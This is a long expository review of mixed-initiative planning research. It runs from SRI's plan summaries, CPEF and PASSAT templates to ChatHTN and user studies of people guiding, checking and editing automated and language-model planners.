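A user with three plans still has to find out how they differ. *Metatheoretic Plan Summarization and Comparison* (Myers, 2006) describes software that uses the metatheory to summarize one plan, compare two, or analyse a whole collection. The software puts into practice her earlier proposal to use the labels to explain plans as well as to request them. In an earlier version of the paper, Myers (2002) tried the software on nine plans for rescuing hostages from the town hall in Mogadishu. One plan lists 50 tasks at several levels of detail, from storming the building to loading a helicopter.

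The software draws on three kinds of label. Some record whether the plan includes a type of activity, such as reconnaissance or refuelling. Others rate the chosen methods as low, medium or high for qualities such as speed and the risk of casualties. Roles show which forces, aircraft and places the plan uses, and the software looks for patterns in them, such as a plan that uses only satellites for reconnaissance. For two of the medium-sized plans, the comparison includes these differences:

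| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Activity found only in this plan | Refuelling | Suppression of enemy air defences |
| Means of reconnaissance | Satellite | Ground team |
| Fatigue of the forces | High | Medium |
| Preparation of the landing zone | Medium | Low |

An officer could understand this far faster than two long lists of tasks. But SRI had written the original metatheory to demonstrate advice, and it contained far fewer labels than the software needed. Myers extended it to 25 features and more than 75 roles, for a library of just over 50 methods.

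Myers also used the labels to measure the distance between plans. For types of activity, she divided the number that appear in only one plan by the number that appear in either. Plans A and B have seven types each and share six, so their distance is 2/8, or 0.25. The distance was 0.14 for the ratings and 0.53 for the roles, so the average of the three is 0.31.

Unlike Myers and Lee's measure, this one could be checked against what a person had intended. Peter Jarvis, who took no part in the research on summaries, had written the nine plans and made some of them as variants of others. The software found distances of 0.08 to 0.15 among the variants of the smallest plans and among those of the largest, and distances of 0.56 to 0.58 between the smallest plans and the largest. Myers calls this a preliminary validation, which is fair for nine plans by one person. It shows that the software can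 recover differences that a plan's author intended. Myers also concludes that the summaries help users understand plans, but she bases this on her own reading of them and reports no test with officers.

Like advice, the summaries are limited to what someone has labelled. Myers expected the software to be useful early in planning, before the user turned to more detailed analysis. *Temporal Summarization of Plans* (Myers, 2007) later added summaries of noteworthy features of a plan's timing.

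Averaging can hide a high rating even when the method is labelled. The software converts ratings of low, medium and high to 0, 0.5 and 1, then averages them across the plan. If four methods in a rescue carry a low risk of casualties and the assault carries a high one, the average is 0.2, which is closer to low than to medium. The commander would presumably want to know about the assault's high risk, but the average doesn't show it.

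Grouping similar objects has the same drawback. Myers points out that the summary of Plan B usefully highlights its exclusive use of air assets for many key roles, including getting teams in and out. In the full list of tasks, the team that storms the town hall arrives there from Riyadh on a commercial flight. The summary lists "commercial flight" and "helicopter" only as two kinds of air asset.

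## Reports from the systems that were built, up to PASSAT

Summaries and comparisons help users judge a plan that already exists. SRI's systems also gave users a growing part in making the plan. In the first system, the Advisable Planner, the software made every decision that the user's advice left open. In PASSAT, which followed a few years later, users could make every decision themselves and override the library as they planned.

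### The Advisable Planner in an air campaign system

The Advisable Planner was a module on top of SIPE-2. Its largest application was CPEF (Continuous Planning and Execution Framework), the air campaign prototype in Myers's report of August 2000. CPEF produced a plan and kept it up to date while people carried it out.

In the demonstration, the user entered the campaign's objectives, along with advice that represented the commander's guidance. The planner produced one or more plans. The user reviewed them and asked for changes, or gave new advice to get a completely different plan. Pilots and other personnel would carry out the actions, so CPEF waited for reports of what had succeeded or failed and then adjusted the rest of the plan.

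SRI had already made it possible to change advice without regenerating the whole plan, and CPEF let users do this during a campaign. One plan included attacks on missile sites to open a sector to friendly aircraft. If more than a set number of those attacks failed, CPEF began to repair the plan, and the user's advice influenced the repair. The planner could send a second mission against the sites, or rework the plan so that no aircraft had to enter the sector.

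Users could also declare a failure that CPEF had not found. In Myers's example, a commander declares that an attack on enemy air defences has failed, although every mission in it succeeded. The commander may want more certainty than the operators require before sending aircraft through the sector. The user could then select any task in the plan, and the planner would remove everything below it and plan that part again. The replacement still had to come from the same library, so the commander could not supply a new approach.

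SRI connected CPEF to a store of plans that other teams in the same research programme could use, and wrote a translator for the store's format. The translator left out the advice that had influenced planning decisions, because the format did not readily support it. Anyone who opened a plan from the store could see the missions but not which of them followed from the commander's guidance. Storing a plan also took almost 15 minutes, so the team had to load the plans before the demonstration in June 1998.

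In *Advisable Planning Systems*, Myers proposed letting users give advice about the planning process as well as the plan. Her examples include "Obtain new intelligence reports before planning the sorties for Sector 1" and a request for three options that trade risk against resources. This was still a proposal four years later. SRI had scheduled most of its work on user guidance for the project's third year, but the programme ended after twenty months.

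The programme also ended before anyone had evaluated CPEF. Myers writes that the nature of air campaigns ruled out a test in real operations, and that the programme's managers found no suitable simulator. SRI therefore wrote its own, which she describes as having "zero-fidelity". It decided at random whether each action succeeded, using probabilities that the user could set, and did not track the state of the simulated world. It could be used to test whether CPEF responded to a failed mission, but not whether the new plan would have worked better. Myers's team meant to use it to compare repair strategies but never got the chance.

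The report describes what SRI built and demonstrated in December 1997, June 1998 and November 1998, the last time for a visiting colonel. Myers writes that someone at the June demonstration suggested finding metrics the planner could use to produce better and better plans. She agreed, but noted that experts in the field would need to help define "better".

### PASSAT's templates and agenda

SRI designed PASSAT (Plan-Authoring System based on Sketches, Advice, and Templates) mainly for planning special operations missions. Users worked with it through a web browser. Its templates correspond to SIPE-2's operators, and each has a purpose, a set of subtasks, and constraints on the objects involved. Some templates describe standard procedures, while others record how someone planned a similar task before, for a real mission or an exercise.

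The user's list of unfinished work is called the agenda. Its entries are planning steps, which are decisions about the plan and not actions in it. "Choose a landing zone" is a planning step, whereas "land the helicopter" is part of the plan. In their 2003 description, Myers and colleagues define three types:

| Planning step | What the user can do |
|---|---|
| Expand a task | Apply a template, write the subtasks, sketch a solution, or drop the task |
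| Instantiate a variable (choose an object for it) | Pick a value that satisfies all the constraints, enter a different value, or mark some values as unacceptable |
| Resolve a constraint | Tell PASSAT to disregard a constraint that the plan does not satisfy |

In PASSAT, one decision often adds several planning steps and removes others. When the user applies a template, PASSAT fills in the variables it can work out from the task. It then adds steps to its agenda for the new subtasks, the remaining variables and the constraints. It immediately checks the constraints it can, removes those that hold and flags those that fail. A constraint it cannot check because a variable is still open stays on the agenda until the user chooses a value.

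Users could also have an automated mode expand tasks by ordinary HTN planning. PASSAT therefore kept most of what the Advisable Planner could do, but the user decided when to use it.

### Getting a team to the town hall

Suppose an officer is planning to rescue hostages from a town hall, and one open task is to get the assault team there. The officer has advised that every landing zone be less than a mile from the hostages. This advice is one of Myers and colleagues' examples, and the planning steps follow their description, but the rest of the mission is invented.

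The officer picks a template for going in by helicopter. It has three subtasks: scout the landing zone, fly the team there, and approach the building on foot. Its variables are the helicopter and the landing zone. It also has four constraints:

- the team has trained with helicopters;
- the team fits in the helicopter;
- the landing zone is large enough for the helicopter;
- the landing zone is out of range of known air defences.

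| What the officer does | What PASSAT does | Steps left |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the task | Shows the step "expand: get the team to the town hall" | 1 |
| Applies the template | Replaces that step with three tasks, two variables and four constraints, and confirms the team's training | 8 |
| Picks a helicopter | Confirms that the team fits | 6 |
| Picks a field two miles from the town hall | Confirms its size and its distance from air defences, but warns that it breaks the advice and adds this to the agenda | 4 |
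| Changes to a football pitch half a mile away | Removes the warning and confirms the pitch's size, but flags the constraint on air defences | 4 |
| Overrides that constraint, having just heard that the missile site nearby is out of action | Removes the constraint from the agenda | 3 |
| Drops the scouting task, since the team has fresh photographs of the pitch | Removes the task | 2 |
| Asks PASSAT to plan the flight | Adds loading, take-off, the route and the landing | 1 |
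| Writes two subtasks for the approach: cross the market, then enter by the back gate | Adds them to the plan | 0 |

The last row assumes that neither subtask needs more planning. The officer has used the library for the outline, left the flight to the software, and departed from the template three times. With the Advisable Planner, the officer could have used the pitch only after someone had updated the record of air defences. The planner would have kept the scouting task, and no advice could have added the route through the market.

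### Templates as guidelines

The Advisable Planner's plans could contain only what its library allowed. Myers and colleagues write that PASSAT instead uses templates as guidelines, so users can override constraints, drop tasks and add their own. They considered this flexibility critical in domains where nobody can provide a correct and complete set of templates.

It also partly answers the military staff who, on seeing SOCAP, asked how they could change its operators. A PASSAT user could depart from a template without rewriting it or running the tests that Desimone's team thought a new operator would need. The change applied only to the current plan, so the template would still require scouting if the next officer used it.

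PASSAT treated advice similarly. Myers and colleagues describe the advice as "relaxable", meaning the user would like the plan to satisfy it but can drop it if necessary. PASSAT checked the developing plan for choices that would violate the advice, whether the user or the automated mode made them. When it found one, it notified the user and added the problem to the agenda.

This solves a problem with the Advisable Planner's soft enforcement, which dropped advice without letting the user say which pieces mattered. The officer in the example saw the conflict between the field and the advice and decided how to resolve it. If the pitch had been full of parked lorries, the officer could have kept the field and accepted a longer walk.

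But a warning can come late. Myers and colleagues' other example is advice not to use more than three landing zones. The first three choices don't break it, so a warning would appear only at the fourth. By then the officer may have planned flights and scouting for the first three, and the best remedy may be to merge two of them. Early choices matter as much here as under soft enforcement, but PASSAT's user learns of the violation and can go back to change them.

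### Too many decisions

In the example, the officer made eight decisions for a single task. Myers tested her summaries on rescue plans with up to 50 tasks. If each task brought only one variable and one doubtful constraint, the user would face 150 planning steps.

This is the overload that Wolverton warned of. PASSAT's agenda already helped a little. Users could filter it by step type or completion, and sort it by type, priority, age or alphabetical order. Myers and colleagues had also designed the 2002 version to track information the user still needed to obtain. But sorting by priority is useful only if someone has set the priorities, which is also a lot of work with 150 steps.

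Wolverton developed two ways to set them automatically and implemented both in PASSAT. The first ranks a decision by how many later decisions it would eliminate. Suppose the officer hasn't decided whether the team should go in by helicopter or by road. Choosing the road makes it unnecessary to pick a helicopter, find a landing zone or check its distance from air defences. Choosing a radio frequency eliminates no later decisions, so the software would put the means of transport near the top of the agenda and the frequency near the bottom.

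Ranking choices by how many other decisions they eliminate is a good way to shorten the agenda, but that number is a poor measure of a choice's importance. The choice between entering by the front door and the back gate may eliminate no other decisions, yet determine whether the hostages survive. An officer who worked down the ranking and ran out of time might leave that choice to the automated mode.

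The second method ranks decisions by the order in which people made them in earlier planning sessions. If officers usually chose the landing zone before the helicopter, PASSAT would suggest that order. Experienced planners may have good but unwritten reasons for their order, and the method could pass that order on to a novice. It could also pass on mere habits, such as leaving the escape route until last. The method needs records of similar missions, so it helps least with unusual missions, where the user departs most from the templates.

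Wolverton implemented the methods and so showed that software could rank the agenda. Finding out whether the rankings help would require comparing officers who had them with officers who did not. The other remedy, handing more tasks to the automated mode, reduces the work but brings back the problem of the traveller whose planner books a badly placed hotel.

### Plans that the library does not allow

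A PASSAT user who overrides a constraint or writes a subtask also gives up the Advisable Planner's guarantee of a legal plan, because the resulting plan may not be one that the library allows.

How much the user loses by giving up the guarantee of a correct plan depends on how reliable that guarantee was. In her 2000 report, Myers explains that a correct plan is one that achieves its goals when the software simulates it using its own model of the domain. She calls this standard "somewhat weak", because unexpected events will usually occur and the model may contain errors. In the rescue example, the library's facts were out of date. A legal plan would have avoided the football pitch because of a missile site that no longer worked, and sent the team to a field two miles away.

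Myers and colleagues give three reasons for overriding a constraint. The user may have more recent information, may know the constraint is too strong for the situation, or may want to explore what would happen without it. In each case the user tells PASSAT to disregard the constraint, but what should happen next differs. If the missile site is out of action, someone should update the record, or PASSAT will also flag the next landing zone nearby. If the constraint is too strong, someone should probably correct the template. If the officer was only exploring, someone must restore the constraint before anyone flies.

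An officer who explores ten alternatives in an afternoon could easily forget one of these overrides, and the finished plan would then depend on an assumption that nobody believes. A commander who has to approve the plan therefore needs to see which constraints the officer overrode and why, because the plan looks equally reasonable on the map whether the missile site is out of action or the officer was only exploring what would happen if it were.

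### When a language model fills the gap

PASSAT relied on the user to supply whatever the templates lacked. Two decades later, ChatHTN, which Xu and Muñoz-Avila extended in 2025, used a language model for this instead and kept a guarantee that PASSAT had given up.

In ordinary HTN planning, a task is defined only by its methods, so a language model cannot tell what a task without a method is for. ChatHTN therefore gives its tasks preconditions and effects. For instance, rescuing a survivor has the effect that the survivor is at a safe haven. When no method applies, ChatHTN sends ChatGPT the task, the current state, and the list of executable actions, and ChatGPT returns a sequence of those actions.

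The reply can be wrong in two ways. It may contain an action that is impossible in the current state, such as picking up a survivor with a drone that is somewhere else. The planner discovers this when it tries to apply the action, and backs up. Or every action may be possible and the survivor may still not end up at the haven. To catch this, ChatHTN adds a verifier task straight after the actions. If the task list was [*t*, *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ] and ChatGPT proposed the actions *a*₁ to *a*ₘ for *t*, the new list is:

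[*a*₁, …, *a*ₘ, *t*ᵥₑᵣ, *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ]

The verifier *t*ᵥₑᵣ has no effects, and its preconditions are the effects of *t*. If they do not hold, the planner can't continue with that sequence. ChatHTN also adds a verifier when it uses one of its own methods, so every plan it returns achieves the stated effects of its tasks.

Xu and Muñoz-Avila's extension saves a successful answer as a new method. To find out when the method applies, the software works backwards from the effects. At each action, it removes the conditions that the action brings about and adds those that the action needs. A simplified rescue by drone has three actions:

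| Working backwards through | Conditions required before it |
|---|---|
| Unload Maria at the haven | The drone is at the haven; Maria is aboard |
| Fly from Zulu to the haven | The drone is at Zulu; Maria is aboard |
| Pick Maria up at Zulu | The drone is at Zulu; Maria is at Zulu |

The software then replaces the names with variables, which produces a method for any survivor who is in the same place as a drone. The planner can use this method for the next survivor without querying ChatGPT again. A query takes several seconds, while applying a method takes a few hundred nanoseconds.

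To test this, Xu and Muñoz-Avila wrote complete libraries for two standard problems, delivering packages and rescuing survivors. They removed one method at a time and ran ten random problems three times each, using GPT-4-turbo, a model from 2023. With learning, the planner made fewer calls to ChatGPT and solved at least as many problems, sometimes more. The test was demanding in that the missing method was sometimes the top one, which could leave ChatGPT to solve the whole problem. But the researchers created every gap by deleting a method they knew how to write, whereas PASSAT's designers worried about gaps that nobody had foreseen.

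The two approaches catch different mistakes. If the officer in the rescue example forgets that the helicopter is still at another base, a planner like ChatHTN would find the mistake when it tried to apply the flight action, while a tired colleague might miss it. But a verifier can check only the effects that someone has written down, so it would pass a route that brings Maria to the haven over a crowded market, even if everyone on the staff would object. ChatGPT is also limited to the actions on its list, so it could not have proposed crossing the market on foot unless someone had already described that action.

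Designers could combine them. The officer could write the subtasks or accept a language model's suggestion, and the software could verify either. Someone would first have to describe the effects of every task and action, including any the officer had just made up. PASSAT's users didn't have to do this, which is one reason they could add a step in a few words.

### Looking for users

In their final report on the PASSAT project, *Plan Authoring Based on Sketches, Advice and Templates*, Myers, Jarvis and colleagues (2004) write that the system lets users develop plans quickly and adapt them to their own preferences. They also report "tremendous interest" in such tools from the military and from space organizations. Their abstract mentions no trial with planners and names no organization that had put PASSAT into use. The claim that users can plan quickly also appears in the 2003 description,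 which gives no planning times.

CPEF has a similar record. In 2000 Myers listed several projects that were going to reuse parts of it, but these were also DARPA-funded research projects. Research programmes took up SRI's software more readily than headquarters did. The case for PASSAT therefore rests on its design and its developers' judgement, and no published measurement supports the claim about speed. This does not show that officers would have disliked PASSAT.

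Almost twenty years later, Gervasio, Myers and colleagues at SRI described why this kind of software had served military staff badly. Their 2023 slides for the International Command and Control Research and Technology Symposium, *SPRITE*, cover earlier tools for planning courses of action, the alternative plans that a staff prepares for a commander. They write that these tools made users learn idiosyncratic interfaces, limited what a plan could contain, and disrupted staff's work with rigid templates, restricted data types and proprietary formats. Staff therefore continued to write up their plans afterwards in PowerPoint, Excel or Word, where no software could analyse them.

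The slides do not name the tools or give figures for these complaints. SRI was also presenting a replacement, which gave it a reason to stress the faults of earlier software. But Myers had spent much of her career building planning tools for the military, and the list reflects poorly on that work. PASSAT's overrides directly addressed the complaint about rigid templates but not the others, since an officer still had to learn a new interface and build the plan inside it.

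The slides contrast this with the Command Post of the Future, which began as a DARPA research programme in 1998 and became a widely used Army system. It lets staff share and display information but does not generate plans. Gervasio and colleagues call it powerful but "click-intensive". SRI added a way for users to automate repetitive work by demonstrating it once. DART, the transport tool that US Transportation Command had adopted in the early 1990s, was likewise used to work on plans that people had made. Both tools entered service by helping with work that staff were already doing, though two cases are too few to establish a rule.

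SPRITE turns parts of finished plans into templates that users can edit. It belongs to AMPT, a Navy planning tool in which staff build plans by hand. Gervasio and colleagues illustrate it with their own trip to a symposium, which involved a flight, a hire car and a hotel. SPRITE replaces every mention of the hotel with the same variable, so the next traveller drives to the hotel they are staying in. It also keeps the relative times of events and can recognize when a plan repeats a task for every ship in a squadron.

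SPRITE comes closer than PASSAT to what the staff in the SOCAP demonstrations had wanted, because users can add to the library without writing formal operators. Its templates are also limited by the plans they were made from. SPRITE keeps the original plan's resource types, so a template made from a trip with a hire car will specify a hire car, even if the next symposium is beside a railway station.

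Gervasio and colleagues tested SPRITE with nine people. Each built a simple plan and a complex plan by hand, and did the same with templates. With templates they needed significantly less time and fewer mouse clicks, and a complex plan took no more effort than a simple one. All the errors were in plans built by hand.

The participants were relative novices, so the researchers gave them a full specification of each plan to enter. They had to work out start times from instructions such as "15 minutes before", which is tedious and easy to get wrong, but they did not have to decide what the plan should contain. The study is good evidence that templates save clerical work. A harder test would have given them a template with one event that did not belong in the new plan, to see whether they noticed it.

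In November 2023, the team expected experiments with naval personnel to continue over the following year and was exploring a transition to the Navy's Maritime Tactical Command and Control programme. SRI had shown SOCAP at Central Command in 1992.

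## Studies of people steering planners

SRI does not appear to have run a controlled user study of advice, sketches or PASSAT. Its papers on them report demonstrations and computer experiments, and its nine-person trial was of SPRITE, a later tool. In *Collaborative Planning with Encoding of Users’ High-level Strategies* (2017), Kim, Banks and Shah credit Myers with the idea of letting users give a planner high-level strategies, but write that nobody evaluated its benefits at the time.

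Other researchers have since tested parts of the idea, but not with HTN planners. Most of the later studies used classical planners, which have no library of methods and guarantee only that each action is possible when its turn comes and that the plan reaches the goals. A classical planner could send a traveller to the airport and back before putting them on a train, which no sensible method for a train journey would include. Language models, the most recent kind of planner, don't guarantee that the actions are possible or that the plan reaches the goals. These studies are therefore better evidence about what people say, notice and trust than about how good an HTN planner's plans would be.

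### Strategies from people, formulas from experimenters

Kim and colleagues asked 36 people, mostly students, to solve two problems from the International Planning Competition, one about aircraft carrying passengers between cities and one about satellites observing objects in space. Each person worked on one of three versions: a basic one, one with quantities such as fuel, or one in which actions take time and can overlap. They saw maps and tables and had 30 minutes per problem to devise a strategy and write out a full plan, both in their own words. Devising the strategy took about six minutes on average.

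This produced 72 strategies. Two experimenters then translated them by hand into PDDL3 preferences, at about three minutes each. Both already knew the language and had practised on strategies from a pilot study. They managed to translate 53. The rest were too vague, such as advice to get past "any bottlenecks". Three of the successful translations show what the work involved:

| Participant's strategy | Meaning of the formula |
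|---|---|
| Get every passenger to meet in city 2 | At some point, all passengers are in city 2 at once |
| Use plane 1 as much as possible | Whenever a passenger is on a plane, it is plane 1 |
| Find a route of at most three turns for each satellite | At the end, each satellite's count of turns is three or less |

The second formula is stricter than the strategy. A PDDL3 preference is either satisfied or broken, so if the planner treats the formula as a single preference, putting one passenger on plane 2 breaks it. The formula then does nothing to keep the other passengers on plane 1, although the participant would still want them there. Kim and colleagues do not report asking participants whether the formulas captured what they meant.

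The third strategy limits a count, which Myers's two templates could not express. Fifteen of the 53 translations needed a new variable in the domain description, for example to count how often a satellite calibrated its instruments. Another 13 changed the formula for the plan's cost. People evidently think of such requests without prompting, but few could have made these changes themselves.

Since the experimenters did the encoding, the study shows whether people's ideas can help a planner, but not whether people can use an advice language. Kim and colleagues gave the planner 30 minutes of computing time for each problem, with and without a participant's strategy. They then calculated the cost of each plan from the original problem alone, ignoring the preferences. Lower costs are better:

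| Problem | Planner alone | Planner with strategies (average) | Participants' own plans (average) | Did strategies help significantly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, basic | 53 | 52.1 | 44.7 | No |
| Aircraft, with quantities | 18,210 | 15,840 | 7,869 | Yes |
| Aircraft, with time | 806 | 707 | 656 | Yes |
| Satellites, basic | 43 | 44.1 | 47.5 | No |
| Satellites, with quantities | 199.8 | 168 | 157.8 | Yes |
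| Satellites, with time | 51 | 46 | 40.3 | Yes |

Kim and colleagues report an average improvement of 12.6 per cent, which matches the average for the four problems with a significant gain. The average over all six problems is about 8 per cent. In the basic satellite problem, the planner had already found the best possible plan, so no strategy could have helped.

They also write that strategies did not substantially increase computing time. The planner had the same 30 minutes with or without them, so the finding is that it produced better plans with strategies within that limit. The comparison leaves out the time people spent devising and translating the strategies.

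In the table, the participants' own plans for the aircraft problem with quantities have less than half the cost of the planner's. Giving the planner their strategies closed only about a quarter of the gap, so participants evidently knew much more about solving the problem than their strategies conveyed. Partial plans might have conveyed more of that knowledge, as Myers intended sketches to do, but the study did not include sketches. The planner could also have helped the participants, since six of their 72 plans were invalid, probably because of arithmetic mistakes.

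Strategies also made the planner's plans more like the participants' own. In every problem, the planner's plan included more of the participant's actions and put more pairs of actions in the same order. But in four of the six problems, the planner's plan still included fewer than a third of the participant's actions. The measure is strict, because an action counts as different if even one detail differs, such as which of two planes makes a flight. Kim and colleagues suggest that people may find the more similar plans easier to understand, but they did not test this.

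These strategies also differ from Myers's advice in that every participant was trying to reduce a cost that the researchers had chosen, with a $25 prize for the lowest-cost plans. A traveller who refuses to fly, by contrast, may be asking for a slower and more expensive trip, and a planner that found a cheaper one by air would have failed. Kim and colleagues varied the penalty for breaking a strategy from 1 to 50 per cent of the estimated cost and found that it made little difference, which they attribute to almost all the strategies having helped to solve the problem. The penalty would matter much more for a wish that raised the cost.

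### Help for people who write their own plans

In *RADAR*, Grover, Sengupta and colleagues (2020) reversed these roles, so that a person built the plan and the software supported them, as in PASSAT. They designed RADAR for a fire chief responding to an emergency. Fire chiefs are hard to recruit, so the researchers tested a sister system, iPass, on 56 students at Arizona State University.

Each student wrote two plans of study for a graduate degree, for randomly generated student records. They had to choose courses, a specialization and a committee under rules such as a minimum of 30 credits. All four groups could check whether a finished plan was valid, and one group had only this check. A second group could also ask for validation, which showed an action that broke a rule and why, such as a missing prerequisite. A third could instead ask for suggestions that completed the plan, and for explanations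 of those suggestions. The fourth had both validation and suggestions with explanations. Each group had 13 to 15 students.

Students who had both validation and suggestions finished significantly faster than those who had neither, but either one alone made no significant difference. However, the recorded times included filling in a feedback form, and students without help wrote significantly more about the features they wanted. Some of the apparent time savings may therefore come from students without help spending longer on the form.

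The students who could ask for suggestions did so about four times, then deleted many of the courses the planner had added. Grover and colleagues conclude that the planner had missed the students' unstated preferences. This is the same problem as the traveller's badly placed hotel, except that the students noticed it. iPass showed its additions in a different colour, and a plan of study is short enough to read through. A student can also judge a course more easily than a traveller can judge an unfamiliar hotel.

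About half the students with suggestions said they were happy with their final plan, compared with six of those who had only validation. The groups were so small that this is a difference of one or two people. Students asked for explanations less than once per plan on average, even in the group that used them most. In their comments, they preferred validation because it identified a specific error when they were stuck.

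iPass was less permissive than PASSAT, since students had to pass the validity check before they could submit a plan. A student who knew that the department would waive a prerequisite had no way to override the rule. The study therefore supports PASSAT's combination of checking and filling in on request, but does not test its overrides.

### Explaining why wishes conflict

The students had little interest in why the planner suggested a course, but people may care more about why they can't have something. Consider again the traveller whose only ship to Edinburgh comes in a package that rules out both the three-star hotel and the train home. Researchers describe such a problem in two ways:

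- A minimal conflict is a set of wishes that no plan can satisfy together, although some plan would satisfy them if the user gave up any one. The traveller has two: {ship, hotel} and {ship, train}.
- A minimal correction is a set of wishes whose removal makes the rest possible, with none removed unnecessarily. The traveller can give up {ship} or {hotel, train}.

Every correction must include at least one wish from each conflict, so a program that has found all the conflicts can work out the corrections.

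In her doctoral thesis, *Explaining Goal Conflicts in Oversubscription Planning*, Eifler (2025) tested explanations of goal conflicts on online participants. They worked on up to three problems: delivering packages with limited fuel, organizing a parent's afternoon, and planning a Mars rover's work. Each goal was worth a fixed number of points, and participants looked for an achievable combination of goals with the highest total. They earned £5 plus up to £2.50 for a good result. Half the groups could click on a goal that the current plan did not achieve and see which of the plan's goals conflicted with it. Each group had at least 50 people for each problem.

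On average, people with explanations scored higher in all three problems. The advantage was significant throughout the session in the parent's afternoon problem and from about 15 minutes on in the packages problem. It was not significant for most of the session in the rover problem, which was the most complex. Eifler found that people who had used the software before did better on the rover problem, so newcomers may have needed longer to benefit from the explanations.

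Her exclusions make the advantage harder to interpret. She removed people who had not completed the study properly and, from the group with explanations, also those who had asked no questions. This removed 31 of 139 people from that group, but only 5 of 92 from the other. People who click through a study without interest probably ask no questions, so the second rule would tend to remove them from only one group. The results are good evidence about people who use explanations, but probably overstate the benefit of offering explanations to everyone.

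Participants asked at least one question about 51 to 53 per cent of the plans they received. When no plan existed for their chosen goals, they asked at least one question 57 to 71 per cent of the time. They rated the explanations about 6 out of 7 for helpfulness, but were not clearly more confident than the other group that they knew which goals could be achieved together.

Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, replaced the buttons with a chat. Language models translated each question into a formal query and the answer back into English, while conventional algorithms found the conflicts. The researchers compared the chat with a menu of fixed questions and standard answers. Their 131 participants had 15 minutes to plan a parent's afternoon with 19 possible goals and 224 minimal conflicts.

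Users did not score significantly higher with the chat (an average of 20.8 points out of 27) than with the menu (20.5). Ten of the 66 chat users and nine of the 65 menu users found a best possible combination. But chat users gave significantly higher ratings when asked whether the explanations had helped them improve their plans and had made the task easier, so such ratings are a poor substitute for measuring the plans themselves.

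Chat users who asked more questions tended to score higher, which was not true of menu users. Fouilhé and colleagues see this as a sign that people benefit more from the chat when they engage with it. But keen participants may both ask more questions and try harder, so the correlation doesn't show that the questions raised their scores.

Many people in a pilot study had struggled to think of questions, so the chat suggested some, and participants chose these about 62 per cent of the time. In a sample of 100 questions, the software correctly identified the type and subject of 91. The researchers did not measure how often its summaries of the conflicts were accurate. A fluent but wrong answer could lead someone to give up a goal unnecessarily.

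The software could also translate a new wish from English into a formula and restate the formula in plain words for the user to check. For example, it would restate "deliver p2 before p0" as p0 waiting until p2 has arrived. Such a restatement would show the traveller who asks to see the castle before the museum that the formula doesn't require a visit to either. However, Fouilhé and colleagues turned this feature off so that everyone worked on the same problem. Participants also saw only which goals a plan achieved, not the plan itself. The experiment therefore tested how well people could choose among fixed goals, but not whether they could express their own or would notice an unwelcome detail in a plan.

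### Editing and approving a language model's plan

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had a language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, write a numbered plan with up to three levels of steps and then carry it out in a simulation, using tools for tasks such as booking flights. The plan looked like an HTN planner's output, but the model had no library of methods to follow. The researchers write that such plans are not guaranteed to be correct, and they suggest that a person could check them.

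They tested this with 248 online participants in four groups. One group could edit the plan before the agent started, one could approve or correct each action as the agent worked, one could do both, and one could do neither. All worked on the same six tasks, which the researchers had chosen so that three had flawed plans and three had sound ones. The researchers rated each plan's quality from 1 to 5, before and after any editing.

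| Task | Original plan | Quality if unedited | Average quality with editing allowed | Correct results with no involvement | Correct results with both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | Flawed | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 75% |
| Television repair | Flawed | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 52% |
| Alarms | Sound | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 82% |
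| Return flight | Sound | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | Sound | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 22% |

Editing made the plans slightly but significantly worse overall. It helped only with the currency exchanges, where the model had put both transactions into one step. The agent carried out one action per step, so with the unedited plan it always missed one. Participants had a button for splitting a step and a tutorial on how to use it, but only about one in eight of those who could edit the plan got both exchanges done.

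All three plans that were sound to begin with got worse after people edited them. The format may explain some of this, because a sensible edit could still break the rule of one action per step. Even so, people using the agent for a simple job like setting alarms would have done better not to edit the plan.

Approving each action was more useful for the trip to Japan. The plan was sound, but while carrying it out the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Participants who could intervene got the right result in 22 to 23 per cent of cases, compared with 3 to 6 per cent for those who could not. Most of those who could intervene still ended up with the wrong trip, even though they could see the request and reject the agent's choice. Across all six tasks, neither kind of involvement significantly increased the share of correct results.

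He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. Among those who could not edit the plans, 79 to 97 per cent trusted each flawed plan. The researchers counted a judgement as right if the participant trusted a plan with the top rating or distrusted any other plan. All four groups were right about half the time, the same as someone who trusts every original plan without reading it. Being able to edit the plans did not improve people's judgement of them.

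The measure is somewhat harsh because it compares trust with the researchers' rating of the plan rather than with the outcome. The flawed credit card plan led to a correct result 78 per cent of the time without any help, so people who trusted it were usually right about the outcome. But participants also misjudged finished work. In the group with no involvement, 63 per cent were wrong about whether the trip to Japan had turned out correctly. Since only 6 per cent of those trips were correct, most of them must have trusted a wrong result. People with more experience of automatic assistants were slightly worse at judging results.

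Participants who edited plans reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and those who supervised the actions reported more effort. This fits Wolverton's warning about overloading PASSAT's users, although these tasks needed only a few actions each.

A newer model than GPT-3.5-turbo would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but it is less clear that people would get better at finding the rest, since they already trusted most of the flawed plans. Participants also worked from the researchers' wishes rather than their own, and earned only five pence for each good plan and each correct result. Someone spending their own money on a trip to Japan would presumably read the itinerary more carefully.

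An HTN planner would have prevented some of these errors. If each currency exchange had been a separate task, the planner could not have finished the plan while any of them was unresolved. It might not have prevented the wrong itinerary, because a plan for a trip to Japan can follow the methods in the planner's library and still leave out the deer park that the traveller asked to visit.
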